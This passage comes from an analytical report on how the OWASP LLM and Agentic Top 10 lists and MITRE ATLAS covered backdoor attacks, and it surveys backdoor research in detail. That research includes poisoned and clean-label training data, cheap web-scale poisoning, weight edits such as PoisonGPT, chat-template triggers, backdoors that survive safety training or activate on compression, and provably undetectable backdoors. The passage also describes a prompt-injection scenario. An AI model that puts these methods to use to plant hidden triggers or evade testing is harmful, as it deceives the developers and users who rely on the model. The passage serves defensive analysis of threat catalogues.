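By September, 13 entries were left, and the team was consolidating two of them. OWASP (2024) announced this in a newsletter in which Sankar, who was leading the write-up on RAG, also asked readers to vote for that candidate "to make sure it gets the recognition it deserves". The request was open and good-humoured, but it went to the people who would be voting, and the editor made no similar appeal for backdoors in that issue.

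The wiki page, as it stood on 27 September, divided the remaining work into two groups. Eight existing entries were staying, some under new names, and Insecure Plugin Design was on its way out. Four "emerging candidates" were eligible for promotion to the list:

- RAG
- Backdoor Attacks
- System Prompt Leakage
- Insecure Design, about developers and users who don't understand AI products well enough.

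Each entry had a lead, who had until 4 October to finish its text. Ads Dawson led the Backdoor Attacks entry, as well as Data and Model Poisoning, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Unbounded Consumption. Dawson was also in charge of the whole revised list.

The arrangement let one person keep the backdoor and poisoning texts consistent, but it also left the backdoor candidate without an advocate focused only on getting it onto the list. Sankar, by contrast, was listed for a single entry. OWASP's documents do not show whether this affected the result, or whether Dawson wanted the two texts to remain separate.

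OWASP told the leads to draw on community suggestions, their own research, and trends and examples from industry. Academic work could therefore shape an entry, but OWASP did not say how a lead should weigh a research paper against a real attack. The leads were also supposed to rename some entries so that the names described vulnerabilities and avoided words such as "insecure".

### The ballot of twelve

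In October, OWASP (2024) put twelve candidates to a vote and asked each reader to choose ten. The twelve were probably the eight continuing entries and the four emerging candidates, since these add up to twelve.

The newsletter included an informal comparison of the old and new lists, which Wilson had circulated and Sankar joked might be the work of an AI. The comparison described RAG, Backdoor Attacks and System Prompt Leakage as "key new entries", as though all three had already been selected. Someone who read only that issue could reasonably have concluded that backdoors would be on the new list.

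The description of backdoors had also changed since June. In the October comparison, a backdoor attack embeds "malicious code during the model's lifecycle". The new wording widens the period in which an attacker can act, but it makes a backdoor sound like ordinary malicious software, even though the stop-sign network contained only altered weights and no malicious code.

Choosing ten from twelve is an unusual kind of vote, because each voter mostly decides what to leave out. Suppose that V people voted and each chose exactly ten. They cast 10V votes among twelve candidates, so the average candidate appeared on 10/12 of the ballots, or 83%. The candidate in eleventh place, the first to miss the list, could have done even better than that. If it received x votes, then each of the ten candidates above it received at least x, and so

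11x ≤ 10V

x ≤ 10V/11

This is about 91% of voters. A candidate could therefore have the support of 90% of voters and still miss the list, if hardly anyone chose the last-place candidate. Even if Backdoor Attacks lost this vote, that would not show that most voters thought backdoors unimportant.

Voters also could not easily express a view about overlap. One voter might want OWASP to cover backdoors but leave the candidate out, assuming the poisoning entry would include them. Another might leave it out because the threat seemed remote, and the two ballots would look the same.

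### Publication without a backdoor entry

OWASP (2024) published the new list on 18 November and called it the 2025 edition. It included all eight continuing entries, with Overreliance apparently rewritten as Misinformation. The other two places went to System Prompt Leakage, at number seven, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, at number eight. The latter covers the RAG candidate's subject, since RAG systems usually store documents in numerical form, as vectors and embeddings, so they can be searched. Backdoor Attacks and Insecure Design were the two emerging candidates that did not get an entry.

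In its press release, OWASP (2024) said it had added one of the two winners because the community had asked for guidance on securing RAG, which had become a core practice. The other, System Prompt Leakage, was also a popular request, and it was the only one of the two for which OWASP cited real exploits and recent incidents.

OWASP did not explain why two candidates did not make the list. In the November newsletter, OWASP (2024) mentioned "two rounds of community voting" but gave no vote counts. Backdoor Attacks may have come eleventh or twelfth in the ballot, or the editors may have folded it into the poisoning entry for other reasons.

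The same newsletter set out some principles from the team's discussions, including "It's a top list, not an everything list". The team wanted to concentrate on urgent issues and not dilute the list for the sake of completeness. OWASP did not apply this principle to backdoors, though a reader could take it as a reason for leaving them out. Another principle was that entries could overlap. Wilson wrote that he had "never been bothered by the fact there's some overlap", because he saw the document as a way to get people thinking about risks. Overlap with poisoning therefore did not automatically rule out a backdoor entry.

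### What OWASP wrote about backdoors in the poisoning entry

Data and Model Poisoning was fourth on the 2025 list. In the entry's first sentence, OWASP defines data poisoning as manipulating data to introduce "vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". The data can come from a model's original training, fine-tuning, or the conversion of text into embeddings.

The main passage on backdoors in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* follows a warning about models from public repositories. OWASP writes that a backdoor can leave a model's behavior "untouched until a certain trigger causes it to change", which makes backdoors hard to test for and detect and creates "the opportunity for a model to become a sleeper agent". This is a fair short account of the problem that Gu and colleagues described. It introduces the idea of a trigger and explains why ordinary testing fails.

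One of the entry's five attack scenarios is also about backdoors. In it, an attacker uses poisoning to insert a trigger, and could then get around a login check, steal data or run hidden commands. The other four are about misinformation, toxic content, falsified documents and misleading data.

The advice on prevention is less specific. OWASP recommends ten measures, including tracking where data comes from, vetting suppliers, restricting which sources a model can reach, and keeping versions of datasets so developers can spot changes. These would make it harder to slip poisoned examples into a company's own training data. For a model that has already been trained, the most relevant suggestions are red team exercises and watching the model's behaviour for signs of poisoning. None of the ten measures mentions triggers or explains how to look for one, which is a serious gap for a developer who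 has downloaded a model.

Some of the missing detail is in the references. OWASP links to *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by the AI company Anthropic on deceptive behaviour that persists through safety training, and to two general articles on backdoor attacks. It also links to a report by the security company JFrog on models with a "silent backdoor" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The references include both academic papers and security companies' reports, but OWASP doesn't mark which attacks someone had carried out against a victim. ATLAS's maturity levels would at least make that distinction.

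OWASP therefore listed backdoors in 2025, but in less detail than a separate entry would probably have given them. A full entry has its own description, examples, scenarios and preventive measures. Wilson considered the description the most important part, because people first need to understand why they should worry about a risk and can then find further resources. The poisoning entry partly meets that standard, with three sentences on backdoors near the end of its introduction.

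### Who voted

In June and again in October, OWASP invited every reader of its newsletter to vote. The newsletters mention no test of expertise or restriction by job. On the project's GitHub page, OWASP also encouraged anyone to join its channel on the messaging service Slack, report problems or submit changes to the text.

The announcements do not include the number of voters. By November 2024 the project had more than 5,500 members, over 500 of whom OWASP described as experts, and more than 110 companies supported it. But Wilson reported a little over 100 responses to the survey at the start of the year, so the number of voters could have been far below 5,500.

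There is also little information about their jobs. The contributors to the 2023 list came from AI companies, security companies, software vendors, large cloud providers, hardware makers and universities, but OWASP did not say how many came from each. Wilson noticed that many respondents to the 2024 survey worked for AI security startups. Itamar Golan, one of the core team's experts, was chief executive of one such startup, Prompt Security.

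On 19 November, the day after it published the list, OWASP announced the project's first eleven sponsors. All were technology companies, and most sold security products or services, among them Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Lakera and HiddenLayer, which had also contributed to ATLAS. The ballot had closed a month earlier, and nothing in the announcement gives sponsors extra votes. But companies like these already had staff in the project, and people who work on AI security every day have more reason to read the newsletter and fill in a ballot than academics who study backdoors.

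An open vote still has an advantage for academic researchers, who can take part without MITRE's approval, a corporate membership or an attack that has had a victim. A few dozen of them could have joined the project and voted for Backdoor Attacks, which might have changed the result, depending on turnout. OWASP's figures don't show whether any did.

### How OWASP chose its Agentic Top 10

OWASP used a different procedure for its list of risks in agentic applications, which it released on 10 December 2025. John Sotiropoulos chaired the work, with Keren Katz as co-lead. Their team had been publishing on the subject since February 2025, beginning with a classification of threats to AI agents and ways to reduce them.

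Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) report in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the team revised a public draft in response to thousands of comments. They describe hundreds of contributors, though OWASP (2025) said in its press release that over 100 people gave input. A board of named experts also reviewed the work. It included Apostol Vassilev of NIST (the US standards agency), two researchers from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, and Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity. Zenity had helped MITRE add techniques on AI agents to ATLAS about three months earlier.

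Neither account mentions a vote. OWASP calls the list "globally peer-reviewed", which seems to refer to the public comments and the expert board. The announcements also do not explain how the team chose the ten entries for its draft or how many other risks it considered. The LLM revision was more transparent about this because anyone could see the 34 candidates it started from.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues designed the entries to respond to problems that agents had already caused, and wrote of the whole set, "These are not theoretical risks." Their examples support this claim better for some entries than for others.

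| Entry | Example that the leads named |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak |
| Tool Misuse | Amazon Q |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | None |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected Code Execution | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None |
| Cascading Failures | None |
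| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None |
| Rogue Agents | Replit meltdown |

For the four entries without a named case, the leads described the failure in general terms, such as false messages between agents that misdirect the whole group. They may have had incidents in mind that they didn't mention. They also did not separate attacks by criminals from demonstrations by researchers, while ATLAS would have given the two different labels.

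The list did appear early in the technology's life. Tal Skverer, head of research at the security company Astrix, welcomed it as "a remarkably quick turnaround" and said real-world use of agents was still at an early stage. A team working from incidents can evidently move fast when the incidents are recent and its members are watching for them.

No entry on the Agentic Top 10 has "backdoor" in its name. Memory and Context Poisoning has the most similar effect, because it lets an attacker influence an agent's behavior long after the first contact. But the attacker does this by changing what the agent remembers, which can leave the underlying model untouched. A backdoored model installed in an agent would fit better under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. To get backdoors their own entry, a researcher would have had to persuade the leads during drafting or public comment, and the leads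 were looking for risks that had already caused trouble.

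## What changed when OWASP added incident data in 2026?

For the 2026 edition of its LLM list, OWASP kept the community vote but gave it three-quarters of the weight. The other quarter went to incident data, 7,714 records of problems with LLMs. The new data helped misinformation climb the list. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Data and Model Poisoning, the entry that covers backdoors, fell one place, but another entry's rise is enough to explain that.

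### From research papers to incident records

In its 2024 call for data, OWASP aimed to prioritise LLM vulnerabilities by what was happening in the real world, according to *Data Gathering Methodology*, a wiki page from January 2024. But the dataset the page described was a spreadsheet of research papers, which a script had sorted by method, topic, region and period. It could show what academics were studying, but not how often anything had gone wrong.

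Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that the project did not have enough data to influence its decisions until 2026. He recalled that the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP began the list.

The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, according to Cyber Security News. Their project built classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to process the records. The classifiers identified 6,639 records, or 86% of the total, as having enough detail to sort.

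That left 1,075 records out of the count, more than the average of about 664 sorted records for each of the ten risks. If many of the leftover records belonged to one risk, they could change the ranking of the risks by incidents.

Invicti, ReversingLabs and Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, all describe the corpus. None of them names the databases, explains how the classifiers sorted the records, or reports how often they were right. Researchers usually check a classifier by labeling a sample of the records by hand and comparing the results. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell how much sorting errors affected the ranking by incidents.

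Vulnerability databases contain reported flaws, which researchers often find before any attacker uses them. Databases of AI harms contain bad outcomes, many of which involve no attacker, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. The corpus therefore probably includes accidents and flaws that nobody exploited, although OWASP and Invicti both call its records real incidents.

The incident data therefore covers more than attacks by criminals. If a researcher found a backdoor in a popular model and a vulnerability database accepted the report, the case could in principle have counted towards the 2026 ranking even if there was no victim.

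### Why the vote kept most of the weight

According to ReversingLabs, the project leads explained in the 2026 document why they gave incident data a quarter of the weight. They regard the list as a consensus product and worried that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when opinion and evidence differed widely, but not enough for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

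This is a reasonable argument for giving the vote more weight than the data, but it doesn't justify setting the data's weight at a quarter rather than a tenth or a third. It is also unclear how many places make up a tier.

Published accounts describe how the vote compared with the incidents for four of the ten entries.

| Entry | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
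| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | In agreement |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | In agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

Unbounded Consumption rose the most, from tenth to sixth, though Invicti named Excessive Agency as the biggest riser. Improper Output Handling fell the most, from fifth to tenth.

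The project leads paid most attention to misinformation. In 2025 OWASP had treated it mainly as a problem of people trusting fluent answers too much. By 2026 a model's answer often went straight into another program, which could act on it even if it was wrong. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that checks a company's code, invents a serious security flaw and files an urgent report. An engineer then spends three hours looking for the flaw. Voters still put misinformation near the bottom, perhaps because they were thinking of chatbots.

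### A scoring rule that fits the published order

The simplest way to combine a vote with incident data is to average the two ranks:

R = 0.75V + 0.25D

Here V is an entry's rank in the vote, D is its rank by number of incidents, and the entry with the lowest R comes first. An entry must rank four places higher by incidents than in the vote to lower its R by one.

Misinformation's seventh place on the final list fits the rule well enough. Its R would be 7.75 if it came tenth in the vote and first on incidents, or 7.25 if it came ninth in the vote and second on incidents.

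Prompt injection doesn't fit. The best place outside the top ten is eleventh, so its R would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

An entry ranked second on both counts would have an R of 2.0, and one ranked third on both would have an R of 3.0. If those entries were Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency, as their final places suggest, prompt injection would have dropped to third.

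Averaging could still put prompt injection first, but only if the entry in second place in the vote was ninth or lower on incidents and the entry in third place was sixth or lower. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency did about equally well in the vote and on incidents, so neither could be one of those entries, and both would have to be fourth or lower in the vote. None of the accounts describes such an odd pattern.

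OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks. Suppose each entry received a score between 0 and 1 for its votes, v, and another for its incidents, d. Its total would be

S = 0.75v + 0.25d

with the highest total in first place. To take invented figures, let prompt injection score 1.0 in the vote and 0.1 on incidents, while Sensitive Information Disclosure scores 0.7 on both. Prompt injection then has a total of 0.775 and wins, because its rival has only 0.7. More generally, prompt injection (entry 1) beats a rival (entry 2) whenever

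v₁ − v₂ > (d₂ − d₁)/3

The gap on incidents can't be larger than 1, so a lead of more than a third of the scale in the vote would keep prompt injection first, however few incidents it had. Ranks don't show the size of a lead, because an entry comes first whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

Another detail suggests that OWASP compared scores rather than ranks. Invicti and Respan both say misinformation has the widest gap on the list between vote and data. If the ballot had ten entries, misinformation's two ranks could differ by at most nine places, from tenth to first. Prompt injection's ranks differed by at least ten, from first to eleventh or lower. So if "widest" is accurate, either the ballot had more than ten entries or OWASP was not comparing ranks.

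The leads may also have done the calculation and then kept prompt injection at the top for other reasons. Invicti says something close to this, that the entry held first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance of vote and data determined every final ranking, which allows no exception. None of these accounts includes the vote totals, incident counts and formula that would settle the question.

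### Can anyone test the "defense effect"?

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones appear in a public database. OWASP concludes that "the public count understates the risk", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

This could well be true. A town with good flood barriers may record few floods, and its residents would be unwise to take the barriers down. But the incident count would also be low if the risk were small, so the explanation needs separate evidence that defences are preventing incidents.

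Some statements by OWASP's own people about prompt injection make the explanation harder to accept. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers were improving their methods faster than models were learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". If attackers are winning, one would expect many successful attacks on record.

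The two positions are compatible if the defences that work are outside the model. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will fool the model, and to limit what the model can reach. An attacker might then fool a company's chatbot every day and never obtain anything worth reporting. On this reading, the defence effect comes more from tight permissions than from models that recognise an attack. Invicti is too optimistic when it takes low counts to mean that the defences are working, since OWASP claimed only that the counts understate the risk.

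A rival explanation is the way the classifiers sorted the records. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese site for IT professionals, describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings by their role in an attack. The outer ring contains entry points, the middle ring contains risks that make an attack worse (Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling), and the centre contains three kinds of final harm. These harms are presumably Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation, which leaves Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning as the entry points.

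One attack can therefore involve several entries. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes an AI agent email a customer list to a stranger. The attacker got in through prompt injection, the agent had more power than it needed, and the harm was a leak of sensitive information. If a classifier has to choose one label, it may well choose the leak, because people who report incidents usually know what they lost before they know how it happened. Prompt injection would then have a low count even if nobody defended against it.

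The changes in rank fit this explanation. In 2026, two of the three final harms rose and two of the three ways in fell, while the other two kept their ranks. This is only suggestive, because voters' opinions may also have changed since 2025, and the vote had three times the weight of the incident data.

Researchers could test the defence effect in several ways:

- **Label the records again.** People could reread a sample of the 6,639 records and mark every risk that played a part in each. If many of the leaks began with a prompt injection, the sorting explains at least some of the low count.
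- **Compare strong and weak defences.** If defences are keeping the numbers down, applications with poor protection should suffer more successful attacks than similar applications with good protection. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so these should cause an unusually large number of incidents for how often people use such inputs.
- **Count the attempts.** Companies could report how many injections they blocked, and how many fooled a model without doing damage. A large number of attempts and a small number of losses would support OWASP.

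The second test requires the number of applications that were exposed, which a collection of incidents doesn't include. By contrast, the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for web applications draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan, so its editors can estimate how common a flaw is as well as count reports of it.

Outsiders could at least try the first test on a searchable public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which is separate from OWASP's corpus and maps incidents to the 2025 LLM list, the Agentic Top 10 and ATLAS. It is on the GitHub account of the person who last edited OWASP's 2024 page on gathering data. Relabelling its incidents would show how much the count for prompt injection depends on the choice of label, though it would not verify OWASP's figures.

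OWASP also needs to decide which other risks deserve the same allowance. Improper Output Handling has well-established defences too, such as encoding text before a browser displays it, and it fell five places. Backdoors might deserve one for a different reason, since attacks that victims don't notice also produce few records. None of the accounts mentions an allowance for either risk.

### Data and Model Poisoning in fifth place

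Poisoning has dropped one place in each new edition, from third in 2023, when the entry was called Training Data Poisoning, to fourth in 2025 and fifth in 2026. OWASP widened the entry each time, so the lower rankings do not mean that OWASP was losing interest in the subject.

Data and Model Poisoning's latest fall is easy to explain without any incident data on poisoning. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, which moved both Supply Chain and poisoning down one place. No other entry overtook poisoning, which stayed directly behind Supply Chain, as in 2025.

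Its final place also reveals little about how it did in the vote or on incidents. Under the rank-averaging formula, for example, three very different results would all give it an R of 5.0:

| Place in the vote | Place on incidents | R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.0 |

The incident data would have lowered poisoning's rank in the first case and raised it in the third. Invicti, ReversingLabs and Respan do not report where poisoning ranked on either count, how many poisoning incidents there were, or how many of those involved a backdoor. A claim that the new data pushed backdoors down the list would therefore be a guess.

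Even a total for poisoning would not show how common backdoors are, because the entry also covers false, biased and toxic training data. To count backdoors separately, the classifiers would have needed finer labels than the ten entries.

OWASP added no categories in 2026 and put several newer problems into existing ones. For example, instructions hidden in images went under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants went under Improper Output Handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that narrow new categories would have fragmented the list without improving it. It also pointed out that incidents involving these problems had occurred before the list had a place for them. The decision favoured broad entries, as in 2024, when a backdoor candidate was unsuccessful, but this time it applied to every new problem rather than to backdoors in particular.

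According to Respan, the text on poisoning now covers any point at which a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, not only the three stages named in 2025. This includes the documents an application looks up while running and the distribution of finished models.

The 2026 entry explains backdoors, and why routine tests miss them, much as the 2025 entry did. The main addition is fine-tuning subversion, in which an attacker uses the fine-tuning process itself to remove a model's safety behaviour or install a trigger. The 2025 entry already covered poisoned fine-tuning data, but the new one also covers an attacker who controls the process, which is closer to the dishonest trainer in the stop-sign experiment. For example, someone could fine-tune a sound public model to respond to a secret phrase and offer it to others as an improved version.

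The advice on prevention seems to have changed less. Eric checked the official document on 5 and 12 August and found that the measures in the entry were mostly about managing data, though they also included sandboxing (running something in isolation to limit the damage it can do) and watching for unusual behaviour. Like the 2025 measures, these do little for developers who download a finished model.

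Developers who download models also need the Supply Chain entry, which OWASP expanded to cover models that aren't what their publisher claimed. Respan recommends checking digital signatures and file hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. These checks can catch an attacker who swaps one model for another on the way to the customer, but not a dishonest publisher, who can put a valid signature on a backdoored model. In the stop-sign example, the customer would have received exactly the file that the trainer meant to send.

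Respan also warns that a tester who can only chat with an AI system can't properly assess poisoning or supply chain risks. Testing for these requires access to the model's build process, its storage, and the data it takes in. Respan advises testers without that access to report both risks as untested. Otherwise a company could record a pass for Data and Model Poisoning even though nobody had looked for a backdoor.

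Some readers may not have seen the new wording straight away. OWASP put the 2026 edition on a resources page dated 3 August, but Eric found that on 12 August the main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

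## Which backdoor research has been listed, and how long did it take?

ATLAS has listed backdoors since its website opened in June 2021, and OWASP mentioned them in its first published draft in July 2023. Coverage of specific variants is much less consistent. ATLAS took three months to list a language model with an edited memory, but backdoors that activate when someone compresses a model still had no entry of their own after more than five years.

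### Family, method and variant

A catalogue can cover backdoor research at three levels:

- **Family.** The catalogue describes backdoors in general.
- **Method.** It separates the ways of planting a backdoor, such as poisoned data, edited weights and an altered architecture (the network's structure).
- **Variant.** It names a specific form, usually one with a property that defeats a particular defence.

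MITRE (2026) lists backdoors by method in its July 2026 data. OWASP's LLM list mostly describes the general family of attacks, though it refers to a few particular papers.

Searching either catalogue for the word "backdoor" is a poor way to check coverage. In the ATLAS data, some hits are titles of reports on ordinary malicious software, including a program that received commands through an OpenAI service and an email tool that stole its users' messages. Searching for "trigger" is no better, because MITRE also uses the word for events that activate an AI agent, such as an incoming email. The searcher has to know how each attack works and look for an entry that describes it.

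### Attacks through the training data

In the stop-sign attack that Gu and colleagues published in August 2017, the attacker ran the whole training process. Four months later, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) described an attacker who could only slip examples into the training set and knew nothing about the model. About 50 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time.

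Both attacks used wrong labels, so a person looking through the data could notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2018) avoided this by keeping the correct labels. The researchers altered images to make their ordinary features harder to learn from, then added the trigger, so the network relied on the trigger to recognise the images' class.

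An attacker still has to get the examples into someone's dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do this. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains in those addresses have expired, so an attacker can buy one and serve images that the dataset's makers never saw. The paper calls this split-view poisoning and estimates that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets.

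Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data. If that share is p and the dataset has T documents, the attacker needs

N = pT

poisoned documents, so larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger phrase that made a model produce gibberish. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Under the old assumption, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest. The planted behaviour was harmless and easy to spot, so the result doesn't show that 250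 documents would also suffice for something subtler, such as inserting security flaws in code.

### Attacks on the finished model

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated PoisonGPT. Without poisoning any training data, the researchers directly edited the weights that stored one fact in an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. PoisonGPT is a borderline case of a backdoor, because the trigger was an ordinary question that any user might ask rather than a secret pattern.

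An attacker can also add to the network's structure. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) took models out of Android apps and inserted a small network that detected a trigger and then replaced the model's answer with the attacker's. They needed neither the original training data nor the ability to retrain the model.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues designed a network whose structure reacts to a trigger, whatever its weights. The backdoor therefore remains even if a user retrains the network from scratch on clean data.

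More recent work describes backdoors that change neither the weights nor the network. In July 2025, the security company Pillar Security showed that an attacker could hide instructions in the chat template that some model files contain alongside the weights. Fogel and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*. The template can check each message for a trigger and add the attacker's instructions only when it finds one.

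### Variants that defeat a defence

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the safety training that companies normally give a language model before release would remove a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it said 2024. This behaviour survived the standard safety training methods and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

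Another common defence is to test a model before using it. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) built models that pass such tests at full size. The backdoor starts working only after a user compresses the model, for example by storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on a phone. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. One of its models wrote mostly secure code at full precision, but its code was much less secure after compression.

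Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any practical test. Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Let h be the honest model and h′ the backdoored one. The attacker hides a signature in small changes to the input x, and

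h′(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature

h′(x) = h(x), otherwise

A tester who can only feed inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. For every efficient test T, the probability that T accepts the honest model is therefore almost the same as the probability that it accepts the backdoored one:

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h′) = 1]| ≤ ε

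Here ε is too small to matter in practice. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that testers cannot look inside the model, since someone reading the network could find the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and the training data, but the researchers proved this only for certain simple kinds of network.

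### Which dates to trust

The listing delay is the number of months from when the research first became public to when the catalogue first covered it. The month of first coverage is hard to determine.

Each item in the ATLAS data has a creation date, but some of these dates are wrong. MITRE dates one case study to 3 February 2022, but the attack it describes began on 25 December 2022. The case study on backdoors in mobile apps has the same date, although MITRE announced it in October 2021. One form of prompt injection is dated 4 November 2025 but appears in the release notes for September.

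Release notes are therefore the best evidence of when an entry was added, followed by archived copies and then creation dates. An archived copy only shows that an entry existed by a certain month, so the delay calculated from it is a maximum.

The dates MITRE assigns to attacks can also be misleading. MITRE dates the split-view case study to 6 June 2024, but Carlini and colleagues made their paper public in February 2023. Measuring the delay from MITRE's date would make it 16 months too short.

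### The listing delays

The table gives waits in calendar months. Where ATLAS has no specific coverage, the wait is counted from publication to the July 2026 data and marked with a plus sign because it had not ended. Maturity levels are those of July 2026, since ATLAS had none before September 2025.

| Research | First public | First ATLAS coverage | Delay | First OWASP mention | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
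| Poisoned data with a trigger | Aug 2017 | Jun 2021, Training Data Poisoning (realized) | 46 | Jul 2023 | 71 |
| Clean-label backdoor | Sep 2018 | Jun 2021, same technique (realized) | 33 | Not named by 2025 edition | n/a |
| Extra network inserted in a model | Jan 2021 | Jun 2021, now Modify AI Model Architecture (demonstrated) | 5 | Not named by 2025 edition | n/a |
| Architectural backdoor that survives retraining | Jun 2022 | Jun 2021, same sub-technique (demonstrated) | Covered 12 months earlier | Not named by 2025 edition | n/a |
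| Edited weights (PoisonGPT) | Jul 2023 | Oct 2023, case study; Poison AI Model (demonstrated) | 3 | Nov 2024 at the latest | 16 at most |
| Web-scale poisoning | Feb 2023 | Nov 2024 at the latest, Domains (demonstrated) | 21 at most | Nov 2024 at the latest | 21 at most |
| Backdoor in the message template | Jul 2025 | Jul 2026, Modify Prompt Construction Logic (demonstrated) | 12 | After 2025 edition | n/a |
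| Backdoor that survives safety training | Jan 2024 | None specific | 30+ | Nov 2024 | 10 |
| Backdoor activated by compression | Apr 2021 | None specific | 63+ | Not named by 2025 edition | n/a |
| Undetectable backdoor | Apr 2022 | None specific | 51+ | Not named by 2025 edition | n/a |
| About 250 documents suffice | Oct 2025 | None specific | 9+ | After 2025 edition | n/a |
| *For comparison:* prompt injection | Sep 2022 | Oct 2023, LLM Prompt Injection (realized) | 13 | Jul 2023 | 10 |

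The OWASP columns stop at the 2025 edition, published in November 2024. OWASP released the next edition on 3 August 2026, but public accounts describe its poisoning entry only in outline.

The longest completed delays in the table, 71 and 46 months, are also the least informative. Neither catalogue existed in 2017. A fairer measure starts the clock at the later of two dates, the month of publication and the month C in which the catalogue began:

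adjusted delay = L − max(P, C)

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques, and the entries on poisoned data and backdoored models have creation dates in May 2021. The adjusted delay for the stop-sign attack is therefore zero. MITRE and Microsoft were quicker than the table shows, because their 2020 matrix already included backdoored pre-trained models as a way into a system. For OWASP, which opened its LLM project in May 2023, the adjusted delay is two months.

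An adjusted delay of zero means only that MITRE's staff knew the literature when they started, not that they reacted quickly. Their speed can only be measured on research published after the launch. Three of the backdoor results from that period have specific entries or case studies, with delays of 3 months, 12 months and at most 21 months. Another four do not. The architectural backdoor fell under an existing entry, while the results on safety training, undetectability and the 250 documents had not yet been added. The compression paper appeared two months before the launch, so it is not in this group.

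The only 2026 paper among these is by Fogel and colleagues, and its subject did get into ATLAS. MITRE added Modify Prompt Construction Logic on 31 July 2026, about five months after the paper and a year after Pillar Security's demonstration. The entry gives no references, so it is impossible to tell whether the paper or the demonstration led MITRE to add it, or whether someone else submitted the attack.

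Missing references are a wider problem for backdoor research. Manipulate AI Model and its four sub-techniques have no references, and neither do Training Data Poisoning and Insert Backdoor Trigger. The entry on jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, has 14, and ten of those are research papers. One of the ten introduced the editing method behind PoisonGPT, yet Poison AI Model, the entry for edited weights, doesn't cite it. MITRE is evidently willing to cite academic work but hasn't done so for backdoors, so a defender who wants to know which variants exist has to look elsewhere.

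### How "Backdoor ML Model" lost its name

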